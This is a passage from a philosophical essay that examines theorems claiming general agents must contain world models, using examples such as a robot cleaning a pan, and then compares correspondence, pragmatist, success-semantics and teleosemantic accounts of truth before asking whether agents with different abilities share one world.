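If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error at depth 101, which allows 50 attempts, is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. At depth 401, which allows four times as many attempts, the maximum error halves to √(0.5/360), or about 0.037.

Even a poor agent reveals a lot if it can pursue long goals. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as a perfect one, but at depth 901 the maximum error is again about 0.075. For rare events, the maximum error can exceed the probability itself. If the pan has a one in a thousand chance of catching fire, the maximum error at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times that probability, so the agent could treat a fire as impossible.

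Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. The method can therefore work even when the theorem's conditions aren't fully met, at least in small environments.

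### What immediate goals leave open

The result does not hold for an agent with only immediate goals. Suppose the robot cares only whether the pan is clean a minute from now, and can either scrub it or wipe it. It needs to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely. It makes the same choice whether the chances of success are 70 and 20 per cent or 90 and 80 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can derive useful limits on the individual transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

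A robot that only has to walk is much closer to this case than to an agent with 50-step plans, so the theorem doesn't show that Genghis had a world model. It does show where Brooks's slogan stops being true. The kitchen contains every detail of the pan's current state, but looking at the pan doesn't reveal how many of the next 50 attempts will succeed, and the robot has to commit itself before it starts scrubbing. If it could practise first, it could learn from the world as Brooks recommended, but whatever it remembered from practising would be part of a world model.

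Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can't be trained to generalise to long tasks without learning a world model. They mean that the agent's policy, the complete rule that determines what it does for each goal and history, contains the information in a world model. They don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also contain a world model.

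An enactivist could reply that the model exists only for the person who questions the agent and does the calculation. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem proves that agents have pictures of the world in their heads, but the agent's success still depends on the facts. If the pan usually stays dirty and the table contains the right actions for a pan that usually comes clean, the robot will lose its bets.

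### Chance and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random. For these agents, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and we can't infer anything about the environment from its choices. The maximum error is also larger. For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.12 at depth 101, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

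Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. The robot might have to choose between failing to clean the pan once and succeeding several times in a row. If each attempt has a 0.7 chance of success, the probability is 0.3 for one failure, 0.343 for three successes in a row and 0.240 for four. A perfect robot therefore prefers three successes to one failure, and one failure to four successes. These two choices alone show that the probability of success is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

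Cifuentes proves that the same limits on the error hold in environments that the agent can't fully observe, even if every state looks identical to it. The agent only has to get the first bet right. After that, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it will eventually come across the pan and scrub it often enough, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. It can therefore achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has done so. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered.

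The goals in this proof are about the true states of the environment. If they were only about what the agent observes, an agent could be perfect without knowing the underlying probabilities. For example, a robot whose camera always shows a blank image can't fail at the goal of keeping that image blank. It is an open problem which probabilities such an agent would still reveal.

An animal's success depends on more than the cues in its umwelt, which matters for the critique because the animal's goals might seem to be defined by those cues alone. The tick, for example, drinks any liquid at the right temperature, but it would starve if it filled itself with warm water. Natural selection acts on whether the tick gets blood, which its cues alone don't guarantee.

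### Bets that require a memory

Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves selection theorems, which derive an agent's internal structure from its performance. These theorems assume only good average performance over a set of tasks, whereas Richens and colleagues' proof assumes a limit on the failure rate for every goal it uses.

Nayebi also uses bets. Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening. Betting on it succeeds 80 per cent of the time and betting against it 20 per cent, so an agent that always bets against it falls short of the best possible success rate by 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75 per cent. An agent that falls short by only 3 per cent can't be betting against it more than 4 per cent of the time. A small shortfall shows much less when the odds are nearly even. If the event has a 51 per cent chance, an agent can bet against it every time and fall short by only about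 4 per cent.

When the agent can't see everything, it needs a memory. Suppose the robot is looking at a closed cupboard and must bet on whether it will see a plate when it opens the door. The chance is 90 per cent if it has just put a plate inside, and 10 per cent if it has just taken the plates out. The closed door looks the same after both histories. If the robot's memory is also the same, it must bet the same way in both cases, and its average shortfall will be about 44 per cent however it bets. Any robot that does better must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

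These even bets show only which outcome is more likely. A robot that bets on seeing a plate might put the chance at 60 or 90 per cent. Nayebi proves that even perfect choices on all such bets needn't determine the probabilities. One can find them by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varying that chance. If a perfect agent prefers the bet to a lottery with a 55 per cent chance but not to one with a 65 per cent chance, the event's probability lies between 55 and 65 per cent.

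An agent can't learn some facts even when its environment is fully observable. Even if the robot knows the effects of each action, it can't tell whether wiping would have worked on an occasion when scrubbing failed, because it can't do both to the same pan at the same moment.

According to Nayebi, the main limitation is that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. A further result, about agreement between agents, is limited in the same way. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets, and neither remembers more than the bets require, their memories must match apart from the labels. But if one robot bets only on cupboards and another only on pans, their memories needn't have anything in common.

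### Knowing only what one can do

The closest link to ecological psychology comes from *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines affordances using an agent's "intents", the results the agent means its actions to have. An action is an affordance in a given situation if its actual result is close enough to the intended one. For a robot that means to pick up a block, closing its gripper is an affordance when the gripper is next to the block, but not when the gripper is across the room and would close on nothing.

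This definition gives the agent's aims a larger role than Gibson's did. The difference is smaller for what Khetarpal and colleagues call task-agnostic intents. For example, the robot's body lets it pick up a nearby block with nothing on top, whether its job is to build a tower or clear the table.

Their theorem implies that an agent that performs well on long tasks using its affordances must have an accurate model of what those actions do. This world model need only be partial, because the theorem doesn't cover other actions. A robot too weak to lift a cast-iron pan needn't know what would happen if it dropped one.

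The error has two parts. Suppose that on tasks of depth 100, the robot's chance of success is usually within 0.1 of the best possible, and that on any given task it has less than a 10 per cent chance of falling further short. The first part of the error is then

½ √( (1 + 0.1) / (100 × (1 − 0.1)) ) ≈ 0.055

The second part depends on luck. The chance that the total error reaches 0.155 is at most about 1.5 per cent.

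Khetarpal and colleagues also explain why an agent might be better off with a partial model. Suppose a task requires one particular sequence of five actions. With 20 possible actions at each step, there are 3.2 million sequences to search, but with only 4 affordances there are 1,024. But if one of the necessary actions isn't among the four, the search will never succeed. They remedy this by giving the other 16 actions a small probability, which works only if someone has already listed them.

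In a simulation, a language model predicted the results of moving three blocks around a table. When the search considered every action, it found no successful plan in the four attempts it was allowed. When the language model first listed the affordances, the search succeeded after 2.75 attempts on average, and the robot finished the task in 5 steps. With a correct list written by programmers, it finished in 2. These averages come from only four runs, so the exact numbers are unreliable. In a separate test, mistaken affordances ruined the search even though the program could predict the result of every action perfectly.

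### Differences that don't matter

A world model can also be partial by ignoring differences between outcomes. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent if they give the same results in the calculations an agent uses to plan. In each calculation, the agent follows some policy π and estimates the worth of a state *s* by adding its next reward *r* to the value *v* of the state that follows:

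*T*_π*v*(*s*) = E[*r* + γ*v*(*s*′)]

Here E is the average over possible outcomes, *s*′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this quantity is the same under both models for every policy and value function in those sets.

Suppose that when the robot puts a plate on a rack, the plate ends up on the upper shelf with probability 0.6, on the lower shelf with probability 0.3 and on the floor with probability 0.1. If either shelf is worth 1 and the floor 0, the average value is 0.9. A model that gives the upper shelf a probability of 0.9 and the floor 0.1 is false, but it also gives an average of 0.9, so the robot loses nothing by using it.

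Suppose the robot also has to keep plates away from a toddler, and for this purpose only the upper shelf is worth 1. The true average is 0.6, but the second model gives 0.9. Only the true probabilities give the right answer for both purposes. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as policies and value functions are added, fewer models remain value equivalent to the true one, until only the true one is left.

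The number of goals matters less than how different they are. If a third goal gives 2 points for the upper shelf, 1 for the lower and 0 for the floor, it is the sum of the first two. Any model that is right about those two is also right about the third, so adding it doesn't make the agent more accurate. An agent could therefore have thousands of similar goals and still know little about its environment.

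Trying to make a model with limited capacity accurate about everything can be harmful. Grimm and colleagues prove that fitting such a model to all the data can miss a version that would have been perfect for the task. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that the usual methods may model irrelevant aspects of the environment. These results agree with the simulations in which perception became more accurate as it had to serve more goals.

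### Facts the agent did not choose

The robot's 0.7 chance of getting the pan clean depends partly on the robot. A stronger arm might raise it to 0.9, and a housefly couldn't clean the pan at all. This fits the relational reading of the critique, since the theorems are about the effects of an agent's own actions. But the robot can't change the chance by preferring a different number, and anyone with the robot and the pan could measure it. Broad competence is therefore hard to reconcile with the plural reading, on which there is no common world.

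The critics are right that an agent can be very successful at a few things without an accurate picture of the rest of the world. But much more of the world is relevant to an agent that can do almost anything.

Enactivists could object that the theorems about transition probabilities leave out death. The theorems assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, but an organism can't come back to life. Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death would make a world model more necessary, because an animal might have to succeed on its first attempt. This is plausible, but their proof relies on the agent always being able to return and try again.

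The theorems also take a list of states and actions as given. One robot might describe plates as clean or dirty, and another only by weight. Each could have an accurate table of probabilities, with no entries in common. No theorem of this kind can explain where the lists came from, which was the critics' main question about framing.

But the choice of states is constrained, because Richens and colleagues assume that the past makes no difference to what happens next once the current state is known. Suppose, in the earlier dishwasher example, that a wash breaks 4 of 10 chipped plates and 1 of 90 whole ones. If the robot doesn't distinguish chipped plates from whole ones, a plate has a 5 per cent chance of breaking in its first wash. Only 6 of the 95 survivors are chipped, so if the risks stay the same, a survivor's chance of breaking in the next wash is about 3.6 per cent. The probability has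 changed although the robot's description of the plate hasn't, so the description doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

Adding chips to the description solves this problem. The colour of the plates could be included or left out without harm. The behaviour of the plates therefore rules out some state spaces but doesn't single out one as correct.

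## How an agent can be wrong about its own world

A robot that ignores chips in plates will be wrong about how many survive the next wash, because chipped plates are more fragile. But the critics say an agent's world consists largely of what it can sense and do, and it isn't obvious what could make its beliefs about such a world false.

Plato faced a similar puzzle. Some of the Sophists, professional teachers in ancient Greece, argued that false judgement is impossible, because judging falsely means judging what is not, and what is not isn't there to be judged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, Plato eventually answered that a judgement has parts. "Theaetetus sits" attributes a state, sitting, to a person, Theaetetus. Both exist, but the judgement is false if he is in a different state, such as standing. By the same reasoning, an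 agent could be wrong even in a very small world if it can combine the parts of that world wrongly. For example, someone who has climbed some steps and failed at others might expect to climb one that is too high.

### The map and the territory

According to the correspondence theory of truth, a belief is true when it matches how things are. In Bertrand Russell's version, a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact and false when there is none. Yudkowsky explains the same idea by comparing beliefs to a map and reality to the territory.

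The essay *The Useful Idea of Truth* describes a psychological test for young children. A child watches Sally hide a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. When the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it, children under about four say the box, and older children say the basket. The older children track where the marble is separately from where Sally thinks it is. Sally's belief is true only if the marble is in the basket, and believing it doesn't move the marble back there.

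Yudkowsky thinks we need separate words for belief and reality because our beliefs determine what we predict, but only reality determines what happens. Someone who believes they can fly may step off a cliff expecting to be safe, but they will still fall. He also imagines an AI that expects to see a blue sky through the window, unaware that its computer is now on another continent, where it is night. A well-designed AI would be surprised but not confused. It would store a new belief, and it would know that storing the old one again couldn't change what its camera shows.

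Yudkowsky doesn't equate truth with successful prediction, though. If someone fires a photon into the gap between galaxies, the expansion of the universe will eventually carry it too far away to ever return. No observation could then show what happened to it. Yudkowsky thinks it is true that the photon still exists, and whether things continue to exist at that distance would matter to anyone deciding whether to send a colony ship that far.

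A commenter on *The Useful Idea of Truth* treats the correspondence theory as settled because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it first. This is a poor reason, since the encyclopedia's article on the theory has two sections of objections.

### Worley's objection

One can check a map of a city by walking round the city, but Gordon Seidoh Worley argues in *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* that nobody can check a belief against reality this way, because looking at the city only provides more experience. The correspondence theory therefore has to assume that a territory exists before it can establish whether one does.

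Worley would rather start with experience, and he counts a belief as true to the extent that it predicts what we experience. In his view, we may later infer an external world from the success of our predictions, but we needn't assume one. He keeps the metaphor as a warning against confusing thoughts with reality, but thinks it otherwise tempts people to imagine a view of the world from nowhere.

Our purposes affect which tests we trust. We need a test to find out whether a claim is true, but we need to know some truths already to find out whether the test is reliable. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. In *The Origin of Uncertainty*, Worley argues that we can solve it only by making assumptions we can't justify. In *Fundamental Uncertainty*, he adds that we choose these assumptions because they help us achieve our goals, and concludes that the truth we can know depends on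 what we care about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to the first part of this argument. People knew that the Nile contained water long before anyone knew that water was H₂O. Similarly, truth can be correspondence to the facts even if nobody tests a belief by comparing it with a fact. Rival theories have the same difficulty. For example, checking whether a belief fits with all of one's other beliefs is hardly easier.

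Two reviews of Worley's book reply to the second part. One, which shares the book's title, *Fundamental Uncertainty*, accepts that what we know depends on where we direct our efforts, but denies that truth does. The other, *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty*, warns against the idea that people can make things true by believing them. But it concedes to Worley that a successful test shows only that a theory predicts well, and that several theories can pass the same tests. It seems right to concede this much. Worley has a good argument that our purposes influence which beliefs we form and how we test them, but it doesn't follow that they influence whether those beliefs are true.

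One of Worley's readers challenged him with an example from the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is on or off and simple rules determine what happens next. A large enough grid could contain a computer, and perhaps observers. An observer inside a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells couldn't write down all million values, but if it believed a complete list of them existed, it would be right. Worley first said it would be right only by coincidence, but later accepted that the observer could treat the list as a hypothesis and become almost certain of it. He and the reader then differed mainly over whether to assume an external world at the start or infer it later.

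### What counts as an eggplant

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, has a different doubt about correspondence. On his website Meaningness, he argues that there is no single correct way to divide the everyday world into kinds of thing. Whether something counts as an eggplant depends on what one is doing with it. A shrivelled one might be fine for a gardener who wants the seeds but useless to a cook. Chapman grants that quantum physics describes the world without regard to context or purpose, but this description helps only with unusual tasks such as designing tiny devices. He thinks that in everyday life a thing can be "pretty much" an eggplant, and no further fact settles whether it really is one.

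This makes truth relative to a context, but not to anyone's opinion. Once the cook has decided to make a moussaka, an eggplant that is rotten inside won't do, even if the cook was sure it would. Chapman also says that people who treat a doubtful case as an eggplant may have to explain why it counts, so he doesn't think every classification is acceptable. Borderline cases are a real problem for at least the simpler forms of the correspondence theory, but for any ordinary cook an orange is clearly not an eggplant.

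### Truth as what works

The American pragmatists tried to explain truth through action and inquiry. William James accepted that true beliefs agree with reality, but he asked what this agreement amounts to in practice. In one of his examples, a starving person lost in the woods finds what looks like a cow path and thinks there must be a house at the end of it. If the thought is true, acting on it leads to food and shelter. James concluded that the true is "only the expedient in the way of our thinking", by which he meant expedient in the long run and on the whole.

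The obvious difficulty is that a false belief can be useful. Suppose a hiker believes that all wild mushrooms are poisonous. She can't tell the species apart and has plenty of other food, so the belief serves her well all her life. It is still false, because chanterelles are edible. Russell made a related objection to James when he said that it is much easier to find out whether popes have always been infallible than whether believing so has good effects on the whole.

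Charles Sanders Peirce, who founded pragmatism, avoided this problem by defining the true opinion as the one that everybody who investigates will agree on in the end. On this view the hiker is wrong, because investigators would find out about chanterelles, and a whole generation can be wrong too. But some facts leave no traces. It may be impossible to discover how many mushrooms grew in a particular wood on a particular day in 1400, though there was presumably a definite number.

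### Success semantics

Philosophy Now's *Mirroring without Metaphysics* suggests that correspondence itself is not puzzling. Anyone who can read a street map understands how a line on paper corresponds to a street. It is harder to explain how a belief, presumably a state of someone's brain, comes to be about streets.

In 1927 the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested an answer based on action. He imagined a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences. If we call this behaviour a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, he thought, the belief is true if the caterpillars are such that avoiding them is useful. Jamie Whyte developed the idea in 1990 under the name "success semantics". It works as follows:

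1. A belief and a desire together cause an action.
2. In some circumstances, that action would fulfil the desire.
3. The same belief could combine with many other desires to cause other actions.
4. The belief's truth condition is the circumstance that guarantees success in all these cases.

Suppose Ann believes that her bus leaves at ten, but it leaves at ten past. She wants to catch it, arrives at five to ten, and succeeds. On a crude version of pragmatism, her belief would be true because it worked. Under success semantics, it also matters what would have happened if she had wanted something else. If she had been trying to avoid a colleague who takes that bus, she might have arrived at five past ten and met him. A ten o'clock departure would have guaranteed success in both cases, so that is the belief's truth condition, and her belief is false even though acting on it happened to work.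 The hiker's belief fails the same test, because if she wanted to poison a rat, she might use chanterelles and fail.

Someone can also hold a true belief by luck. One of Worley's readers gave the example of a person who happens to check a stopped clock at ten o'clock, the time it shows. The person's belief is true and will lead to success, but they lack a reliable way of finding out the time. The reader argued that a good prediction doesn't always come from an accurate map, which counts against treating the two as the same thing.

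Success semantics has more trouble with true beliefs that lead to failure. Ann may correctly believe that the bus leaves at ten and still miss it because she trips on the way to the stop. Whyte's supporters can require all the other beliefs behind her action to be true as well, but she may have no belief about whether she will trip. Adding "and nothing else goes wrong" to the truth condition would absurdly make her belief about the timetable false whenever she falls over.

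Even with this problem, the theory is useful for testing the affordance-based critique. It ties the content of beliefs to action closely enough for any ecological psychologist, but it still makes the truth of Ann's belief depend on when the bus leaves. Beliefs can therefore get their content from what an agent does without their truth depending on the agent's opinion.

### Content from selection

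Teleosemantics bases the meaning of a representation on its history instead of what it might achieve. A signal represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to track. Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the main versions in the 1980s, used the example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails to warn one another. Even if most slaps are false alarms, they still mean danger, because beavers benefited from diving at the sound only when there was danger. Since the meaning depends on what made the signal useful in the past, a slap can be false today.

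Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, put the theory in terms of optimisation in 2023, saying that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. He thinks this explains what the map metaphor leaves out, which is why a map is about a city and not the other way round. The two match each other equally well, but the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit the city. Demski also imagines a blindfolded person who is in Paris but believes they are in London. Their beliefs about their surroundings may be detailed and entirely wrong, so beliefs can't simply be about whatever they match best.

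On Demski's account, a critic of the optimisation claim could use optimisation to explain error. That optimisation could be natural selection, which doesn't require a mind, rather than the agent's own.

### The frog and the pellet

The standard test case for these theories is a frog that snaps at flies. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that some fibres in a frog's optic nerve respond to small, dark, moving objects. A frog will also snap at a lead pellet that moves past in the right way. Whether the frog is wrong about the pellet depends on what the nerve signal represents. The table shows whether the signal would be true or false in four situations.

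| What the signal represents | Edible fly | Poisonous fly | Lead pellet | Nothing there (a fault in the eye) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small, dark, moving thing | True | True | True | False |
| A fly | True | True | False | False |
| Food | True | False | False | False |

Millikan thinks the signal represents food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they swallowed something nourishing. Karen Neander, another supporter of teleosemantics, argued that it represents a small, dark, moving thing, because the visual system's function is to detect such things. Jerry Fodor thought that natural selection couldn't settle which of these the signal represents. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all the small, dark, moving things were flies, and the flies were food, so a frog that tracked one of these tracked the others too.

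Fodor's objection is a serious problem for working out exactly what the frog represents, but it matters less here because the frog can be wrong on every row of the table. The bottom row is particularly relevant because food is a relational property, as in Varela's example of the bacterium and sucrose. What feeds a frog depends on its digestion, but a lead pellet doesn't nourish the frog even if the frog snaps at it.

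Success semantics also favours food as the content of the frog's signal, if we can credit a frog with a desire to eat. The two theories disagree about a frog that a chemist has assembled from atoms. It has no evolutionary history, so according to teleosemantics its signals represent nothing, and it can't be wrong about the pellet even though it behaves like any other frog. According to success semantics, its signals have content from the start, because all that matters is what its actions would achieve. This seems to be an advantage of success semantics, at least as a theory of what an agent is getting wrong now.

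### Failing and being mistaken

Jaeger and colleagues distinguish failing from being mistaken. A bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient may run out of sugar or meet something dangerous at the top. It has then failed to get what it needs, but they think it is too simple to have a wrong model of the world. A cognitive agent, in their sense, can have a model that doesn't match the world. It can also revise that model when things go wrong, whereas bacteria get new models only through natural selection.

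This fits awkwardly with an earlier part of the same paper, which says that all organisms, including bacteria, have internal predictive models that are often wrong. Perhaps the paper means that a bacterium's "model" is just an expectation built into its chemistry, roughly that more sugar means better conditions. The expectation can be wrong, but the bacterium cannot hold it separately from its response and correct it.

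If so, the important difference is whether an agent can discover its own errors. A rat that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food usually avoids the taste afterwards, so it has corrected its behaviour. On Millikan's view, a frog that kept snapping at pellets would be making a mistake without ever discovering it. The same could be true of the bacterium under teleosemantics. Whether we call its error a "mistake" or a "failure" is then largely a question of terminology.

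Jaeger and colleagues reject the idea that affordances exist independently of agents, but they rely on the difference between how things are and how an agent takes them to be. Their definition of a cognitive agent only makes sense if the world is a certain way regardless of what the agent takes it to be. They also accuse people who think the brain is literally a computer of mistaking the map for the territory.

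### "I can climb this step"

Suppose Dana has 75-centimetre legs and is standing in front of a 70-centimetre step. By Warren's ratio, the highest step she can climb without using her hands or knees is 66 centimetres. She looks at the step and thinks, "I can climb this."

Dana's belief is relative to her body, because it is partly about her own legs. It is false, though the same belief would be true for someone with 95-centimetre legs. Dana can't make it true by believing it, since that doesn't lengthen her legs or lower the step.

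In a case James described, which seems to point the other way, a mountaineer who has to leap across a gap is more likely to get across if he believes he can. Similarly, Dana might have a 50 per cent chance of climbing a 65-centimetre step if she hesitates, and a 70 per cent chance if she is confident. Her belief would then help her succeed by making her push harder, but her muscles determine how much difference that makes. She could easily be wrong about how much confidence helps her.

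Dana could also make the belief true by putting a box in front of the step, but that would be changing the situation to fit the belief, which is different from just holding it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared a shopping list with a detective's record of what the shopper buys. If butter is on the list and the shopper buys margarine, changing the list doesn't correct the mistake. But the detective should change the record if it's wrong about what the shopper bought. Dana's belief is like the detective's record, and her wish to get up the step is like the shopping list.

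Her purpose affects what she means by "climb". If she only wants to get on top of the step, she can sit on the edge and swing her legs up, and in that sense she can climb it. Chapman is right that context matters here, because it determines which claim she is making. But she can still be wrong about that claim. If she meant climbing without hands, she can't make the belief true afterwards by deciding that she meant something else.

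Most of the theories agree that Dana is wrong about the 70-centimetre step, because she will try to climb it and fail. They differ more over beliefs she never tests. Suppose she wrongly thinks that a 60-centimetre step is too high for her, and always uses the ramp beside it. None of her predictions fails, just as the dogmatic AIXI was right about everything it went on to see. If the ramp is equally quick, the belief doesn't inconvenience her either. Success semantics still counts it as false, because if the ramp were closed, she would give up on a step she could climb. Peirce could say that anyone with a tape measure would find out that she is wrong. Worley could say that she would experience success if she tried. But if she never tries, the length of her legs and the height of the step make this true, not any experience she actually has.

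Even a theory that puts the body at the centre of intelligence can need this kind of fact. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) describes intelligent behaviour as control that helps an organism to keep itself going, partly by discovering affordances, but it defines the accuracy of a prediction partly by its match with the world. "Trueness" is how close the predictions are on average to the actual value, and "precision" is how close they are to one another. If Dana guesses that the highest step she can climb is 74, 75 and then 76 centimetres, her guesses are precise, but their average is 9 centimetres above the true value of 66. Guesses of 60, 66 and 72 centimetres are much less precise, but their average is right. Poth and colleagues say that the tick's chances of landing on an animal also improve as it predicts more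 accurately where the smell is coming from.

### Room for error on the three readings

Error is easy to explain on the selective reading, where agents pick out different parts of one world. A tick that drops when it smells butyric acid from a laboratory bottle has responded to something real, but there is no mammal beneath it.

The relational reading leaves as much room for error, provided that the relation doesn't include the agent's opinion of it. Whether Dana can climb a step depends on her legs, her strength and what she is trying to do. She could never be wrong if a climbable step were defined as one she believes she can climb, but neither Gibson's nor Chemero's account requires that definition. If she can't climb a step today, her belief that she can is false, even if practice might let her climb it next month.

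This reading is also compatible with the correspondence theory. Philoponus, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, compared truth to the fit of a shoe, which is in the relation between the shoe and the foot rather than in either one. The facts a belief corresponds to can also be relational. The theory doesn't require those facts to be independent of minds, since the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart accepted it while holding that reality is mental.

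The plural reading has much more difficulty explaining error. If a world consists only of how things appear to one agent, then whatever seems right to that agent is right. Ludwig Wittgenstein said of a similar case that we can't talk about "right" at all. A defender could answer that appearances conflict over time, as when Dana expects to get up the step and then finds herself still at the bottom. Worley's account shows that such surprises can explain a good deal of error. But surprises can't explain a mistake that never comes to light, such as Dana's belief about the 60-centimetre step.

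Dana's surprise also needs an explanation, and her expectations can't provide it, because they were wrong. The obvious explanation is that her legs are too short, whether or not they seem so to her. A defender of the plural reading who accepts this can account for error, but only by allowing Dana's world to contain facts that don't depend on how things appear to her. Showing that anyone else shares that world would take a further argument.

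## Whether agents with different abilities share one world

Suppose Dana's friend Sam, whose legs are 95 centimetres long, walks straight up the 70-centimetre step that she can't climb. Most people would say Dana and Sam met the same step, but only Sam's legs were long enough for it. On the plural reading, there is no common step behind Dana's and Sam's, just as Uexküll thought no umwelt ranked above the others. The American philosophers Nelson Goodman and Hilary Putnam reached related conclusions by thinking about descriptions instead of senses.

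### Many right descriptions

Goodman argued in 1978 that we make worlds by making "versions", which include scientific theories, everyday descriptions and paintings. He gave the example of the statements "the sun always moves" and "the sun never moves". An astronomer can accept both, because each is true in its own frame of reference. Goodman thought we can't say anything about how things are apart from every frame. When two right versions conflict, he preferred to say that they are true of different worlds. He still thought that a version can be wrong.

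Putnam's view, internal realism, was milder. He held that we can ask what objects exist only within some scheme of concepts. Suppose there are three plates on a table. Someone who counts only plates finds three objects. Some logicians also count every combination of plates as an object, so they find 2³ − 1 = 7: three single plates, three pairs and the whole set. Putnam thought neither count was correct in itself, but that once we choose a way of counting, the answer isn't up to us. He rejected a "God's-eye view" and explained truth as what people would accept under ideal conditions, an account he later gave up.

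In both examples, a rule converts one description into the other. An astronomer who knows how the sun moves relative to the earth can calculate how the earth moves relative to the sun. Someone who counts three objects can read "there is an object made up of plates A and B" as a roundabout way of saying that A and B are both there. If two descriptions convert into each other without loss, it is simpler to suppose that they describe the same situation.

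The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected to Goodman that nobody made the stars. Goodman answered that we make stars as we make constellations, by choosing where to draw boundaries. This is plausible for the Great Bear, which is a group only because people grouped its stars. But those stars were shining long before that, and drawing the boundaries differently wouldn't change when they formed.

### Could we recognise a separate world?

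The philosopher Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacked the assumption that there could be schemes so different that their users live in different worlds. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If two groups have different conceptual schemes, neither can translate the other's language.
2. To have a scheme in this sense, a creature must be speaking and not just making noises.
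3. A speaker has detailed beliefs and intentions, and we can hardly find out what these are without translating what the speaker says.
4. Evidence that a creature has a scheme is therefore also evidence that we can translate it.
5. So we could never recognise a scheme that was too different for us to translate.

Davidson admitted that step 4 needs more support and added a second argument. People who believe in schemes usually say that each scheme organises or fits something neutral, such as experience. Davidson replied that this notion of fitting the evidence isn't intelligible either. He argued that saying a theory fits all possible evidence adds nothing to saying it is true, and that we don't understand what it would mean for a language to be largely true but impossible to translate.

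Davidson's examples are persuasive. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that the Hopi language contains a metaphysics so foreign that nobody could "calibrate" it with English, but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. Davidson also pointed out that different points of view make sense only if we can plot them on a common coordinate system. For example, we can say that two photographs show a mountain from the north and from the south only because we can place the mountain and both cameras on one map.

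Davidson considers whether a chain of translations could lead to a language we cannot translate. If we could translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, he asks how we would know that they were translating it. If they told us so, we would have reason to wonder whether we had understood them.

This argument works well against anyone who tries to establish the plural reading by describing other worlds. Uexküll could explain the tick's world in ordinary German only because smells, hair and warmth are also part of a world his readers knew. *Is internal realism a philosophy of scheme and content* applies the objection to Putnam and concludes that his internal realism is largely unsatisfactory because it depends on the idea of a scheme.

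But Davidson's argument is about translation, so it applies only indirectly to ticks, which don't speak. It also relies on a step from what we could recognise to what could exist. Thomas Nagel objected to this step by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, and if one of them became a philosopher and used Davidson's argument, he might conclude that there was nothing there to understand. Nagel's example is a good reason to think that reality may exceed our concepts, but it doesn't support the plural reading, because the people he imagines live in the same universe as physicists.

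### Testing claims about what one can't sense

Perspectival realists accept that all knowledge comes from some point of view but deny that each point of view has its own world. Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, compared science to colour vision. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor, but some have only two and confuse certain reds and greens. Both groups see colour from a point of view, but they respond to the same light, and anyone who knows the receptors' sensitivities can predict which colours each group will confuse. Giere thought that instruments have perspectives too. For example, a gamma-ray telescope and an ordinary one produce very different pictures of the Milky Way.

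The philosopher Michela Massimi adds that a claim made from one perspective has to stand up to assessment from others. For example, one physicist might find a liquid's viscosity by measuring how quickly a steel ball sinks through it, and another might calculate it from the way the liquid's molecules interact. They work with different concepts, since a single molecule has no viscosity, but if their figures disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake.

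Instruments let people test claims about senses they don't have. Humans can barely detect the polarisation of skylight, which bees use to navigate. In the 1940s the zoologist Karl von Frisch watched bees dancing on a horizontal comb, where the dance points towards food as long as the bee can see the sky. When he rotated a polarising filter above the comb, the dance changed direction.

The bees responded to something von Frisch couldn't see, and nothing in his own experience made them do so. This is easy to explain if he and the bees were under the same sky. A defender of the plural reading could still say that the filter, the comb and the bees all belonged to von Frisch's world, and leave the bees' response unexplained, so the experiment doesn't prove that he and the bees shared one world.

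### The grid of cells

Worley and his reader argued about whether an observer inside the Game of Life could be right in claiming that a complete list of the cells' values exists. In this game, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step.

Unless the pattern was simple enough to summarise, an observer inside the grid who stored one value per cell would need every cell to record the whole pattern, which would leave no room for the observer. In a grid of a million cells, a memory of 10,000 cells could hold at most 1 per cent of the values.

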